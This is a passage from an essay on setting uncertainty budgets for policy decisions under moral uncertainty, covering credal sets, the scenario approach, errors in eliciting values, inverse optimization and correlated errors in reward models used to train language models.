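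The same reasoning applies to a smaller uncertainty set. If the credal set contains every distribution over the value functions within a budget of Γ, the chance constraint is the same as the ordinary robust constraint for that budget. Robust optimization without probability is therefore a special case of this approach.

It doesn't take complete ignorance to end up with full protection. Suppose the official trusts the original model of independent, symmetric errors but thinks there is a probability κ (kappa) that the model is wrong and anything could be true. The upper probability of violation is then

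(1 − κ) × (probability of violation under the model) + κ.

With a 1% limit and 100 weights, the exponential bound gives a budget of 32.5 at κ = 0.5% and 37.1 at κ = 0.9%. But at κ = 1% the doubt alone uses up the whole limit, so the probability of violation under the model would have to be zero. If the model is 100 coin tosses, this requires full protection, and an official who is 99% sure of the model gets no benefit from it.

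A 1% doubt about a whole way of assigning weights seems modest. One could respond by choosing a less demanding limit, since at ε = 5% the same doubt raises the budget only from 24.5 to 25.3. This suggests that a government shouldn't set ε much lower than its doubt about the model behind the calculation.

### Turning a cent into a dollar

The budget can also be interpreted in terms of bets, without any distribution. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk describe probability as a game. A player called Reality moves through an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible next event. Before each move, a player called Sceptic can bet on what Reality will do, at prices that another player, Forecaster, may set. The upper price of a ticket is the smallest amount of money with which Sceptic can match the ticket's payout whatever Reality does. De Cooman and Hermans proved that Walley's theory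 gives the same prices when the number of moves is limited and Forecaster's beliefs determine the available bets.

For the 100 weights, Reality reveals one deviation η at a time. The official acts as Forecaster and offers to sell each deviation at a price of zero. Sceptic pays nothing in advance, receives η times the stake if η is positive, and pays the official if η is negative. By offering this price, the official expresses the opinion that the errors are not biased in the harmful direction, even given the errors revealed so far.

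Sceptic starts with one cent and always stakes about 29% of their current money. Each deviation multiplies their money by 1 + 0.29ηᵢ, so it never runs out. By the straight-line argument, this factor is at least exp(θηᵢ − θ²/2) with θ = 0.303. If the total deviation reaches about 30.3, the 100 factors together turn the cent into at least a dollar. For example, if 66 errors are at the harmful extreme and 34 at the helpful one, Sceptic ends up with about $1.77. If the errors split evenly, almost none of the cent is left.

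A ticket that pays a dollar when the total reaches the budget therefore has an upper price of at most about one cent. An official who thinks the ticket is worth much more should reconsider whether they would sell each deviation for nothing.

De Cooman and Hermans proved a law of large numbers for event trees with the same kind of meaning. Roughly, the longer the game, the more confident a coherent Forecaster should be that the bets they accept won't lose money on average. Their bound is much looser than Cozman's and would require a budget of 85.8 for 100 weights instead of 30.3.

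For the factory, this game could also test the planner's estimates, which would be hard to defend if somebody kept turning cents into dollars by betting against them. De Cooman and Hermans use their theorem to score forecasts this way, and the score depends only on the forecasts for situations that arose. But they assume that people can find out, at least in principle, which alternative is true, and bets about which values are correct never settle. The official can therefore use the game to see what their opinions imply, but not to test them.

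### Choosing the credal set

The official started with the problem of choosing Γ and now has to choose δ. The same problem arises in distributionally robust optimization. For example, the sets in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) have a parameter M that limits their size. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting such parameters by splitting past data in half, estimating the mean and variance from one half, and making the set large enough to include the estimates from the other. A government can't use this method if it has no record of its errors.

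An official could build the set of distributions from judgments. *A framework of distributionally robust possibilistic optimization* (2022) uses nested regions, each with a degree of confidence. For example, the official might be at least 90% confident that the total deviation is below 20 and at least 99% confident that it is below 30. The set, called a credal set, then contains every distribution that fits both statements. A budget of 30 meets the 1% limit on the probability of a larger deviation. But this only restates the official's second judgment, so the theory didn't help them choose the budget.

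Still, choosing δ seems easier than choosing Γ. It requires judging how far a typical weight leans, which people can discuss without thinking about how 100 errors combine. The official can also start with a policy and find the values of δ for which it is acceptable. A policy with a reserve of 40 points meets the 1% limit for any δ up to about 0.097, so officials who disagree about δ may still agree about the policy. Using a single distribution doesn't avoid the choice, since it amounts to choosing the smallest possible credal set.

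Mistakes about δ matter more when there are many weights. If the official assumes δ = 0.1 but should have allowed for 0.12, the bound on the probability of violation rises from 1% to about 1.8% for 100 weights and to about 10% for 2,000.

### Learning with a set of distributions

Very wide credal sets may never narrow. Suppose the official could somehow check ten weights and found all ten at their harmful ends. Each opinion in the credal set is equivalent to some number of imaginary earlier checks, which the official adds to the real ones. If an opinion is equivalent to a million checks that all came out helpful, the chance that the next error is harmful is still only about 0.001%, while if its imaginary checks were all harmful, the chance is 100%. If the set has no limit on the number of imaginary checks, the bounds stay at practically 0% and 100% however many weights the official checks.

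The usual remedy is to leave out the opinions that evidence changes least. If no opinion counts for more than two imaginary checks, the ten harmful errors narrow the range to between 83% and 100%. Choosing two is another decision about size, although it has less effect as evidence accumulates.

This kind of learning causes a problem for the budget, because Cozman's theorem requires that errors in some weights leave the bounds for the next one unchanged. If the official would revise those bounds, δ has to cover the highest mean that the revised bounds could allow after any evidence. Someone limited to two imaginary checks who saw 99 harmful errors would allow a probability of up to 100% that the last error was harmful too, so δ would have to be 1 and the formula would require full protection. To justify a small δ, the official must be confident that the weights lean only slightly, and must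 keep this limit even if many errors point the same way. This is less extreme than believing in independence with a mean of exactly zero, but it rules out the kind of learning that seems most reasonable about values.

Learning can also make a credal set less precise. In the urn example, the probability of green was between 25% and 50%. If someone reports that the ball isn't blue, it is between 33% and 67%, which is a wider range. A more troubling case is dilation, where the range widens whatever the person learns. (Dilation is different from the probability dilution in satellite tracking.)

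Suppose a policy fails only if the orchid has rights, and the official gives this a probability of exactly 0.5%. The official has no opinion at all about whether rivers have rights, so that probability could be anything from 0% to 100%, and considers the two questions independent. A philosopher then proves either that both claims have the same answer or that they have opposite answers. If the answers are the same, the probability that the orchid has rights is

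0.005p / (0.005p + 0.995(1 − p)),

where p is the earlier probability that rivers have rights. Since p could be anything, so could the result. If the answers are opposite, the same is true with p and 1 − p swapped. The policy met the 1% limit before the proof and fails it afterwards, whichever result the philosopher proves. An official who knows this in advance might prefer not to listen.

One reply is that the official is right to become less certain, because the proof connects a question on which they had a definite view with one on which they had none. A single distribution would hide that lack of a view by requiring a precise value for p. Having some opinion about rivers also limits the loss of certainty. If p lies between 10% and 90%, the upper probability of failure after either proof is 4.3%, and if p lies between a third and two-thirds, the policy still passes.

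Alternatively, the government could decide in advance to keep the policy whatever the philosopher proves. Before the proof, this plan has a 0.5% probability of failing, because the failure probabilities under the two possible proofs average out. The government then avoids the incentive to ignore evidence, but it must keep a policy that no longer meets the limit under its updated beliefs. I don't see how it can avoid both problems while keeping the very wide range for rivers.

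### Credal sets in machine learning

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) links the size of a credal set to the evidence more systematically. It considers models that must avoid very bad outcomes, such as a harmful medical treatment. For each new case, the method finds the distribution of outcomes that best explains similar cases in the training data. It then keeps every distribution under which those data are at least α times as likely as under the best one. At α = 1 only the best distribution remains, and as α approaches zero the set approaches the set of all distributions.

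For example, suppose half of the similar cases had a bad outcome and α is 0.15. With ten similar cases, the set includes probabilities of a bad outcome from 22% to 78%. With 1,000, the range is 47% to 53%. The method then picks the prediction with the smallest worst-case tail loss over the set. Löhr and colleagues tested it on classification and reinforcement learning, including cases where the new data differed from the training data. They found that it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with little reduction in average performance.

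This gives sets that narrow with evidence, but someone must still choose α and decide which cases are similar. The formula is also unhelpful for the government. No errors in its weights have been observed, so all distributions explain the data equally well. The set therefore contains every distribution, and the government needs full protection.

Chau and colleagues measure how imprecise a credal set is by finding the largest difference between the averages implied by its lower and upper probabilities, over a chosen class of functions. In tests on classifiers that may decline to answer when they are too uncertain, this measure performed well against existing ones, especially when there were too many categories for those to handle. A government could use a measure like this to find out which of its weights it knows least about, although finding a large gap wouldn't show how to close it.

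Credal sets can also represent differences between groups of people. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025) imagine a scientist who has insulin measurements from several German hospitals but doesn't know how representative each hospital is. The credal set contains every weighted average of the hospitals' distributions. Their tests can check whether one country's set equals another's, lies inside it or overlaps with it.

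To apply the tests to values, surveys of different regions could replace the hospitals, and the tests could show whether any mixture of opinions in one country matches a mixture in another. The tests rely on independent samples from each source, so they suit the case where citizens disagree and the government can survey them. They can't provide a credal set for a single correct value function that nobody can sample.

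## Can the probability be a weight of importance instead?

Credences and credal sets both represent what an official believes about the correct values. But engineers sometimes use a probability distribution to record how much each case matters. They can then look for a decision that fails only in cases making up at most 1% of the total importance, without estimating how likely any case is.

### Drawing value functions at random

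The usual method is the scenario approach. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, De Farias and Van Roy pioneered it in 2004 for sequences of decisions, and Calafiore, Campi and Garatti did so for robust optimization in general.

Suppose the government divides its spending among ten programmes and knows how each dollar affects the 100 considerations. It wants to spend as little as possible while scoring at least 200 points under every admissible value function, which gives infinitely many constraints. The government chooses a probability distribution over these functions, and a computer draws N of them independently. The government then finds the cheapest plan that scores at least 200 under all N, which is an ordinary problem with N linear constraints.

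This plan accounts only for the value functions that the computer drew. Its failing share is the probability that the chosen distribution gives to the value functions under which the plan scores below 200.

### How many draws are enough?

If the government fixed a plan in advance and the plan's failing share is above ε, each draw has a chance of more than ε of exposing the problem. The chance that none of N draws exposes it is therefore below (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 1%, 1,375 draws bring this chance below one in a million.

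But the government chooses its plan after seeing the draws, so the plan may suit them unusually well. The proof limits this effect by using convexity, which here means that if two plans are acceptable under a value function, any mixture of them is too. In a convex problem with d quantities to choose, at most d of the draws determine the solution, and removing any of the others changes nothing. Take any d draws and the plan they determine. The chance that this plan has a failing share above ε and still passes the other N − d draws is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d draws, so

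P(failing share > ε) ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced this bound with a much smaller one:

P(failing share > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of the N draws land in a region with probability ε. The two sides are equal for problems in which exactly d draws always determine the solution, so no tighter bound holds for all convex problems. With ε = 1%, d = 10 and a limit of one in 100,000 on the right-hand side, this bound reduces the required number of draws from 8,675 to 2,942.

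Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler condition that is enough to satisfy this bound:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here N is the number of draws, ε is the largest failing share that the planner accepts, d is the number of quantities the planner chooses, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number β is the chance that the planner tolerates of an unlucky set of draws, one that produces a plan with a failing share above ε. For ε = 1%, β = one in a million and the government's ten programmes,

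N ≥ 200 × (13.82 + 10), or about 4,760 draws.

The exact formula requires only about 3,260 draws. A smaller β adds relatively few draws, because β appears inside a logarithm. Reducing it to one in a trillion adds about 2,760 draws to the number given by the simple formula.

The number of uncertain weights doesn't appear in the condition. The draws must be independent, but within each draw the 100 weights can depend on each other in any way. Dividing "quiet streets" into four periods therefore doesn't affect the guarantee, as long as the four new weights vary together in the distribution.

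Some decisions are not convex, such as whether to build a bridge, because half a bridge is useless. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) extends the theorem to yes-or-no choices. With ε = 1%, each such choice adds about 139 draws to the number the simple formula gives.

The planner can also tighten the bound after solving the problem. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents software that counts the draws needed to reproduce the solution and calculates a bound from that count. For example, if only two of 4,764 draws determine the government's plan, its failing share is at most about 0.47%, again with β at one in a million.

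### Why the guarantee is exact

In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) say that the distribution sometimes gives the actual probability of each case, and at other times "simply describes the relative importance we attribute to different instances". They also point out that the computer draws cases from the same distribution that the planner uses to measure the share of cases that fail.

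These two roles explain why the theorem holds exactly for importance. A factory that uses past machine hours as its draws has to assume that days are independent and that future days will resemble past ones. The government needs neither assumption, because it specified the distribution and its computer draws from it. Those draws are random, even though no random process produced the correct values.

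Campi and colleagues used the method this way to design a device that cancels noise in a system with four unknown constants. They drew 5,206 versions of the system and found a design that keeps the variance of the output below 1.16 in all but at most 1% of possible versions, with β at one in ten billion. A particular system has only one set of constants, so the 1% doesn't have to be a frequency of failure.

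For the government's plan, the two small numbers mean different things. The one in a million is an ordinary frequency. If the government repeated the whole procedure many times, at most about one run in a million would produce a plan with too large a failing share. The 1% is a share of importance. The plan is guaranteed to fail only admissible value functions that together hold at most 1% of the importance.

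This reading can also justify the original budget of 24.3. If the government assigns importance as though the 100 scaled deviations were independent and symmetric, Bertsimas and Sim's bound applies to that assignment. A policy with this budget then fails value functions that together carry less than 1% of the importance, whatever the correct values are. Independence is now part of the government's decision about what matters, and the government has to defend that decision.

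### The share depends on the measure

A measure here is the rule that assigns importance to sets of value functions. Suppose an orchid's survival is worth between 1 and 1,000 points. One policy saves the orchid but loses 10 points elsewhere, so it does more harm than good if the orchid is worth less than 10. Another destroys an equally valuable orchid but gains 950 points elsewhere, so it does more harm than good if the orchid is worth more than 950.

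One official spreads importance evenly over the number of points. Another spreads it evenly over the logarithm of that number, so the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each get a third of the importance.

| Policy | Fails if the orchid is worth | Failing share, uniform in points | Failing share, uniform in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the orchid | less than 10 | 0.9% | 33.3% |
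| Destroy the orchid | more than 950 | 5.0% | 0.7% |

With a 1% limit, the first official approves only the policy that saves the orchid, and the second approves only the one that destroys it. They agree on which values are admissible and when each policy fails. Drawing more value functions would only measure each official's shares more precisely.

A measure uniform in the logarithm removes the earlier dependence on the unit. The city council's river project failed under 23% or 45% of the exchange rates, depending on the unit, but under this measure it fails under 33% in both. However, the measure is sensitive to the bottom of the range. If the orchid could be worth as little as 0.1 points, the failing share of the policy that saves it rises from a third to a half. If the orchid could be worth nothing, the measure is undefined, because zero has no logarithm.

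The same choice affects engineering problems. For the noise-cancelling device, Campi and colleagues drew two parameters uniformly from a square. One of the system's constants depends on these parameters and can lie between 0.45 and 0.95. By the paper's formula, the constant is above 0.94 in more than 99% of draws. If they had drawn the constant itself uniformly, it would be above 0.94 in only 2% of draws.

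Engineers have looked for a principled way to choose a distribution. Bai, Tempo and Fu defend the uniform distribution with two worst-case criteria in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. Lagoa and Barmish replace a single, "rather arbitrary" distribution with a class of distributions motivated by manufacturing in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*. Neither approach settles the disagreement about the orchid, because both officials use a uniform distribution and differ over the scale, and no manufacturing process produces the orchid's value.

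With many weights, the measure also has to specify how they vary together. According to the abstract of *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, supposedly neutral analyses in water planning make implicit assumptions about the range and independence of the uncertain factors. The assumption about independence can greatly change the failing share. For the policy with 100 one-point weights and a budget of 24.3, the failing share is about 0.001% if the measure treats the deviations as independent and uniform. It rises to about 9% if ten underlying questions each move ten weights together and the measure treats the answers to those questions as independent and uniform. Each individual weight has the same uniform distribution in both cases.

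Bertsimas and O'Hair sampled uniformly from the values that fit a questionnaire. This choice matters because drawing each of the 100 weights separately gives almost no importance to errors with a common cause.

### Satisfying more than one measure

Officials who disagree about importance can sometimes still agree on a plan. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, consider two participants with different distributions over the same cases. If the second distribution gives every set of cases at most α times the probability that the first does, then a decision's probability of failing under the second is at most α times its probability of failing under the first.

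For the orchid, the measure uniform in points is at most 6.9 times the logarithmic one. A failing share of 0.14% under the logarithmic measure therefore guarantees less than 1% under the other, but reaching 0.14% instead of 1% takes about seven times as many draws. In the opposite direction the factor is about 145, too large to be much help.

The officials could also draw N cases each and require the plan to pass all of them. Campi and Calafiore show that the two failing shares, ε₁ and ε₂, then satisfy

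ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂ ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − β. So if the officials use ε = 1%, neither share exceeds 1%, and together they can barely exceed it. The plan also meets the limit under any mixture of the two measures. It may of course be expensive, because it has to satisfy the value functions that either official considers important.

### What the last 1% can contain

A failing share measures how much importance a policy leaves unprotected, but not how badly the policy does there. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which a planner wants to choose the smallest possible number x. In one case in a million, x has to be at least a million, and in all other cases zero is enough. Full protection requires x to be a million, while a planner who accepts a failing share only slightly larger than one in a million can choose zero. Calafiore and Campi use the example to show how much x can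 fall when the planner accepts a tiny failing share. But in the ignored cases, x falls short of the requirement by a million.

With many uncertain inputs, the ignored region can also span a wide range of input values. Garatti and Campi (2013), in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design*, describe a box of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. The region where every input is below a half stretches from a corner to the centre but has less than 0.1% of the box's volume. They recommend looking for such regions to leave out, since this can greatly improve a design.

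For values, the equivalent region may be the one that matters most. If a measure treats ten weights as independent and symmetric, the value functions in which all ten lie in the harmful halves of their intervals receive less than 0.1% of the total importance. A government that consistently favours its own policies would make errors of this kind, and a 1% limit would let it ignore them all.

Bounding the size of the failures by sampling is much harder than bounding their share. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues bound the size by assuming that the measure gives at least some minimum probability to the neighbourhood of every case. The number of draws needed then grows exponentially with the number of uncertain inputs. For 100 weights, halving the tolerated error would multiply the number of draws by roughly 2¹⁰⁰. The assumption matters because sampling never explores "holes" in the distribution,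 as Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019) point out in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*. If the government gives no importance to the view that orchids have rights, no draw will include it.

The government can find the worst result of a policy with a linear score without sampling. It can add up the damage from all 100 weights, as it did for full protection, and publish the worst total next to the failing share. A policy with a failing share of 0.5% and a worst total of 190 seems much safer than one with the same share and a worst total of −5,000.

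### Who sets the weights?

Campi and Calafiore stress that the theorem holds for every distribution. This helps engineers who have observations but don't know the distribution behind them. It also means the theorem holds for absurd importance weights as well as sensible ones. If the government puts all the weight on its nominal value function, every draw is the same, and a policy with no reserve has a failing share of zero.

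Importance weights can still be more honest than a made-up probability. The government can publish them as a moral decision, and a critic who thinks orchids' rights deserve more than 0.2% of the importance can object without disputing a forecast. How the weights vary together is also a moral decision to publish and debate, though this is easy to overlook when independence looks like a technical assumption.

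But the government would have to explain what makes one value function more important than another. The weights are credences if they reflect how likely each value function is to be correct, and population shares if they reflect how many people hold it. A separate notion of importance might reflect how well people can justify a view, or how serious it would be to violate it. Seriousness fits poorly with a fixed limit on the failing share, because a view under which the policy is a catastrophe and one under which it is slightly disappointing both count as failures.

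The government also needs a reason to count failures instead of using the same importance weights to average the scores. Garatti and Campi describe averaging as an alternative use of the distribution in engineering. Suppose a policy must score at least 200 points, and it scores 201 under value functions with 99% of the importance and −900 under the rest. It meets a 1% limit on failures, but its average score is about 190. If scores are linear in a value function's weights, averaging them is the same as using one value function with the average weights, so there is no need for an uncertainty budget. Someone who prefers the limit could reply that averaging requires points under different moral views to be comparable, or that a policy should be acceptable under nearly every reasonable view and not just good on average.

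That reply makes the 1% limit harder to justify. Unlike a factory's bad days, a policy's failure under a moral view lasts as long as the policy does, so the limit determines which views the government may disregard. If the government recognizes 20 moral views and gives each 5% of the importance, a 1% limit requires the policy to satisfy all of them. If it divides one of those views into ten variants with 0.5% each, the policy can fail under any two of them.

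## Can the frequency come from how values are elicited?

People's answers to questions about their values vary, even though the correct weights are not drawn from any distribution. A council may prefer the clinic on Monday and the river on Thursday without any change in its values. The value function is then fixed and the answers are random, so a procedure that turns answers into an uncertainty set can have coverage. If a procedure with 99% coverage were repeated many times with the same council, about one set in a hundred would miss the council's true value function. The rule for moving satellites when their ellipsoids overlap also got its guarantee from random measurements of fixed positions.

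### From inconsistent answers to a cap

In the questionnaire method that caps the number of wrong answers, someone had to choose the cap. A measured rate of inconsistency can take the place of that choice. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent about 75–85% of the time. Suppose people repeat the same choice 80% of the time, and every answer has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. Two answers to one question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

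p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8.

This equation has two solutions, 11.3% and 88.7%. The smaller one applies if people are right more often than they are wrong.

On average, 5.6 out of 50 answers are then wrong. The probability that at most 11 are wrong is 99.2%, and for at most 10 it is 97.8%, so 11 is the smallest cap that gives at least 99%. The uncertainty set contains every list of weights that contradicts at most 11 of the answers. It includes the true weights exactly when at most 11 answers are wrong, so its coverage is 99.2%. This holds even if the analyst uses earlier answers to choose later questions, as long as the error probability stays the same.

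| How often people repeat a choice | Probability that an answer is wrong | Cap for 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14.6% | 14 |
| 80% | 11.3% | 11 |
| 85% | 8.2% | 9 |

The guarantee requires the mistakes in the answers to be independent, but the errors in the 100 weights can depend on each other in any way. Independence of those errors was the hardest assumption to defend for the original budget. If the government approves only policies that pass under every value function in the set, at most 1% of questionnaires will lead it to approve even one policy that fails, no matter how many policies it checks against that set.

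To see how much such a set rules out, suppose the city council does have an exact exchange rate of 5 healthy years per kilometre of clean river. An analyst asks 50 questions, each on whether a kilometre is worth more or less than a given number of healthy years, from 3.05 to 7.95 in steps of 0.1. If six answers are wrong, spread evenly over the questions, the rates that contradict at most 11 answers run from about 4.25 to 5.75. The river project restores 6 kilometres, so it is worth at least 25.5 healthy years and meets the council's requirement of 25.

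This result depends on assuming the same error rate for every question. Suppose instead that the council always answers 30 of the questions correctly and in effect tosses a coin for the other 20. It still repeats 80% of its answers on average, but an average of 10 answers are wrong instead of 5.6. A cap of 11 would then give only 75% coverage, and the analyst would need a cap of 15. Asking each question several times would reveal this pattern.

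### Errors that all point the same way

Repeating the questions doesn't reveal a bias that affects every answer. Suppose the council's true rate is 4, but the questionnaire has a photograph of a river on a sunny day, and the council answers as if its rate were 5. If it makes the same random mistakes as before, its answers look exactly like those of a council whose true rate is 5, and the analyst again gets a set from about 4.25 to 5.75. The river project passes, although at the council's true rate it is worth only 24 healthy years.

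The council still repeats 80% of its answers. For the ten questions with numbers between 4 and 5, the probability of a wrong answer is now 88.7%, the other solution of the equation above. We can't tell from consistency whether a person is usually right or usually wrong in the same way.

The table gives the coverage for different biases. With 500 questions, the numbers in the questions are ten times closer together, and the 99% cap is 73.

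| Bias in healthy years per kilometre | Coverage with 50 questions | Coverage with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 82% | about 0.1% |
| 1 | about 20% | practically 0% |

More questions make the coverage worse, because the set shrinks around the wrong rate. With 50 questions, the set is wide enough to include the true rate fairly often despite a small bias.

An analyst could test for the effect of a photograph by leaving it out of half the questionnaires, but a bias in the council's settled opinions is harder to test for. If the council sincerely gives too little weight to future people, a careful questionnaire will cover the council's own value function and miss the correct one. So the 99% applies to the respondent's values, and someone who wants a guarantee about correct values also has to argue that the respondent's values are correct.

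### Close calls and the size of the set

People probably make more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. Chen and Liu use a standard model of this, in which a person adds a random error to the expected utility of each option and chooses the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer tail on one side, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

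1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)/σ)),

where V_A and V_B are the expected utilities and σ is the size of the typical error. When the options differ by 2.1σ, the person picks the worse one 11% of the time. At a difference of 0.5σ this rises to 38%, and at 5σ it falls below 1%.

This matters for questionnaires that use earlier answers to narrow down the weights quickly. They tend to ask about close calls, so the answers may contain more errors than the repetition rate for ordinary questions suggests, and a cap of 11 could then be too low.

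Chen and Liu estimate the utility function and σ together by finding the pair that makes the observed answers most probable. They require the utility function to increase with money, to reflect aversion to risk, and not to rise too steeply. Only the utilities of the amounts that appear in the questions affect the probabilities, so the estimated function can consist of straight lines between those amounts. The problem is then convex, so standard software can solve it reliably.

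They also prove bounds on the estimation error. With N different amounts and K questions, the error at those amounts is of order √(N/K) if the questions are varied enough to determine every utility. Otherwise the error may never disappear, however many questions the person answers. The estimate of the whole function has another error of order 1/N, because the true function may curve between the amounts. To remove both errors, an analyst has to keep adding amounts, and add questions faster than amounts.

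Chen and Liu suggest using these bounds in future work to set the radius of an uncertainty set around the estimate. That would give the set a coverage guarantee, but the bounds seem far too loose for this at present. They contain the factor 2 + 2exp(2c), where c is the highest value the analyst allows for 1/σ. The simulations use c = 100, which makes the factor larger than 10⁸⁶. The utilities in the bound are divided by σ and can't differ by more than 100 at any amount, so the bound rules nothing out, though it does show how quickly the error shrinks.

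The simulations use an artificial decision-maker whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose σ is 10. By the formula above, it picks the better option at most 52.5% of the time, much less consistently than real people do. With 200 amounts and well-chosen questions, the largest error in the scaled utilities fell from 0.41 after 200 questions to 0.15 after 1,000. With less varied questions, it fell only from 0.48 to 0.24. The true scaled utilities lie between 0 and 0.1, so even the smallest of these errors was larger than their whole range. The utilities of a more consistent decision-maker would presumably be easier to learn.

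In another test, Chen and Liu fixed σ at 1 or 100 instead of estimating it. The error then barely fell, even with 5,000 questions.

### Sets learned from past decisions

When there is a record of people's decisions but no questionnaire, inverse optimization can infer the weights that would make those decisions the best choices. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) extends this method from a single estimate of the weights to an uncertainty set with a coverage guarantee. It needs only the decisions, whereas earlier methods could adjust the size of a set only if someone observed the true values of the uncertain inputs and compared them with predictions.

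Their main example is a ride-hailing company that suggests routes to drivers. Each driver has their own impression of each road's cost and picks the route that seems to have the lowest total cost. The company uses some past trips to estimate the costs and holds back the rest, say 99. For each of these 99 trips, it finds the costs closest to its estimate that would make the driver's route the best one. It measures closeness by the angle between the two lists of costs, because multiplying all the costs by the same positive number doesn't change the best route. It then makes the uncertainty set just large enough to include the 95th smallest of the 99 angles.

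The next driver's angle is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering. There is therefore a 95% probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest original angle and that the set contains costs that explain the driver's choice. For 99% coverage, the company needs to hold back at least 99 trips.

Lin and colleagues assume that the drivers, together with their trips, are independent draws from one distribution. The ranking argument requires only exchangeability, which means that the next trip could just as well have come anywhere in the record. Exchangeability could not replace independence in the original budget, because that calculation relied on errors in different weights cancelling. Here the weights don't have to be exchangeable with each other, because the past trips directly show how far drivers' choices tend to be from the estimate.

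However, the set covers the next driver's choice, not the true costs of the roads. To draw conclusions about true costs, Lin and colleagues assume a limit on how far drivers' average impression of them is from the truth, and their bound on the quality of the suggested routes gets worse as that limit grows. Similarly, a government that applied the method to past ministers' decisions would learn which weights might explain the next minister's decision. If all the ministers neglected future people, the set would reflect that neglect.

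The method can still improve decisions. A single estimate of the weights sometimes makes several options tie, and the tied options may include very bad ones. In an example by Lin and colleagues, such a tie led to a recommended decision that cost 35 more than the best one under the true weights, while the robust decision cost the same as the best.

They also simulated 1,000 decision-makers on a route problem with 120 uncertain costs and a knapsack problem with ten uncertain item values. Compared with decisions based on a single estimate, the robust decisions reduced the average loss relative to the true optimum by 20–30% for routes and 40–57% for the knapsack. The robust decisions also seemed better to the simulated decision-makers. Most of the improvement came from raising the coverage from 0 to 50%. Beyond that, the improvement levelled off or fell slightly. On the route problem, the robust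 decisions had no benefit with only 160 observations for estimating and calibrating.

In these simulations, each person's perceived cost or value was the true one multiplied by a random number between 0.5 and 2, plus some noise. The random numbers had the same distribution for every road or item, so people judged relative costs and values roughly correctly on average. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when everyone shares a bias about particular roads.

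### What share of people would object?

When citizens disagree, a 1% violation rate can mean that 1% of them would object to a policy, and the government can check this with a survey. If it chooses a policy, then asks 1,000 randomly chosen people about it and at most four object, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the population would object.

The government could also use the sample to choose the policy. The scenario theorem allows this if people replace the value functions that a computer drew. The government would look for the cheapest plan for its ten programmes that is acceptable to all of about 3,260 randomly chosen people. At most 1% of the population would find that plan unacceptable, except in about one sample in a million. But there may be no plan that satisfies everyone in the sample, in which case the government has to accept a higher rate of objections.

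Mistaken answers are a problem when the target is as low as 1%. If 11.3% of answers are wrong, a policy that everyone finds acceptable will still draw about 113 objections from 1,000 people. Asking each person seven times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about four, but only if the mistakes were independent. People remember what they said a minute ago, so their repeated answers are likely to be more consistent than independent answers would be.

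The share of objectors also depends on whom the government can sample. Future people and animals can't answer a survey, and small children can't answer one like this. A policy that harms only them could have no objectors. The share doesn't reflect how strong the objections are, either. Closing the only hospital in a remote valley might affect less than 1% of the population, and it would count the same as a slightly inconvenient timetable that annoyed as many people.

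So a survey can tell the government how widely acceptable a policy is, but not whether it is fair to the people who object.

### Reward models that are wrong together

Reward models, which guide the training of language models, also learn from people's answers. Training several reward models and seeing how much they disagree is one way to find out how uncertain a score is without building a full posterior over rewards.

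In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman.

But reward models can also agree and all be wrong. According to Hahami and colleagues, a 2023 study of groups of reward models by Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining their scores cautiously helped, but that the models could share failures. Taking the lowest score could even do worse than taking the average if the group was too small or its members too similar.

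Disagreement among reward models is an unreliable measure of error because it doesn't reflect errors the models share. Suppose each of ten models has an individual error with a standard deviation of one point, and they all share another error of the same typical size, perhaps because the people who compared the answers preferred long ones. Averaging the ten scores reduces the individual part to about 0.32 points but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average has a typical error of 1.05 points. A developer who relied on the spread of the scores would underestimate that error by a factor of more than three, and training 100 models would make the underestimate worse.

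Banerjee and colleagues use the spread to decide how far a language model may move from its original behaviour. Their method penalises changes to an answer's probability more heavily when the reward is more uncertain. They prove that, with suitably matched limits on the changes, this never raises the probability of ending up worse than the original model. The proof assumes that reward errors are independent across answers and have a mean of zero, so it does not cover the shared preference for long answers.

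In a toy problem with three possible answers, the ordinary method did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the cautious method. For tests on language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 models with each method for every combination of language model and source of rewards:

| Language model | Source of the rewards | Worse than the original, ordinary method | Worse than the original, cautious method |
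|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten trained reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
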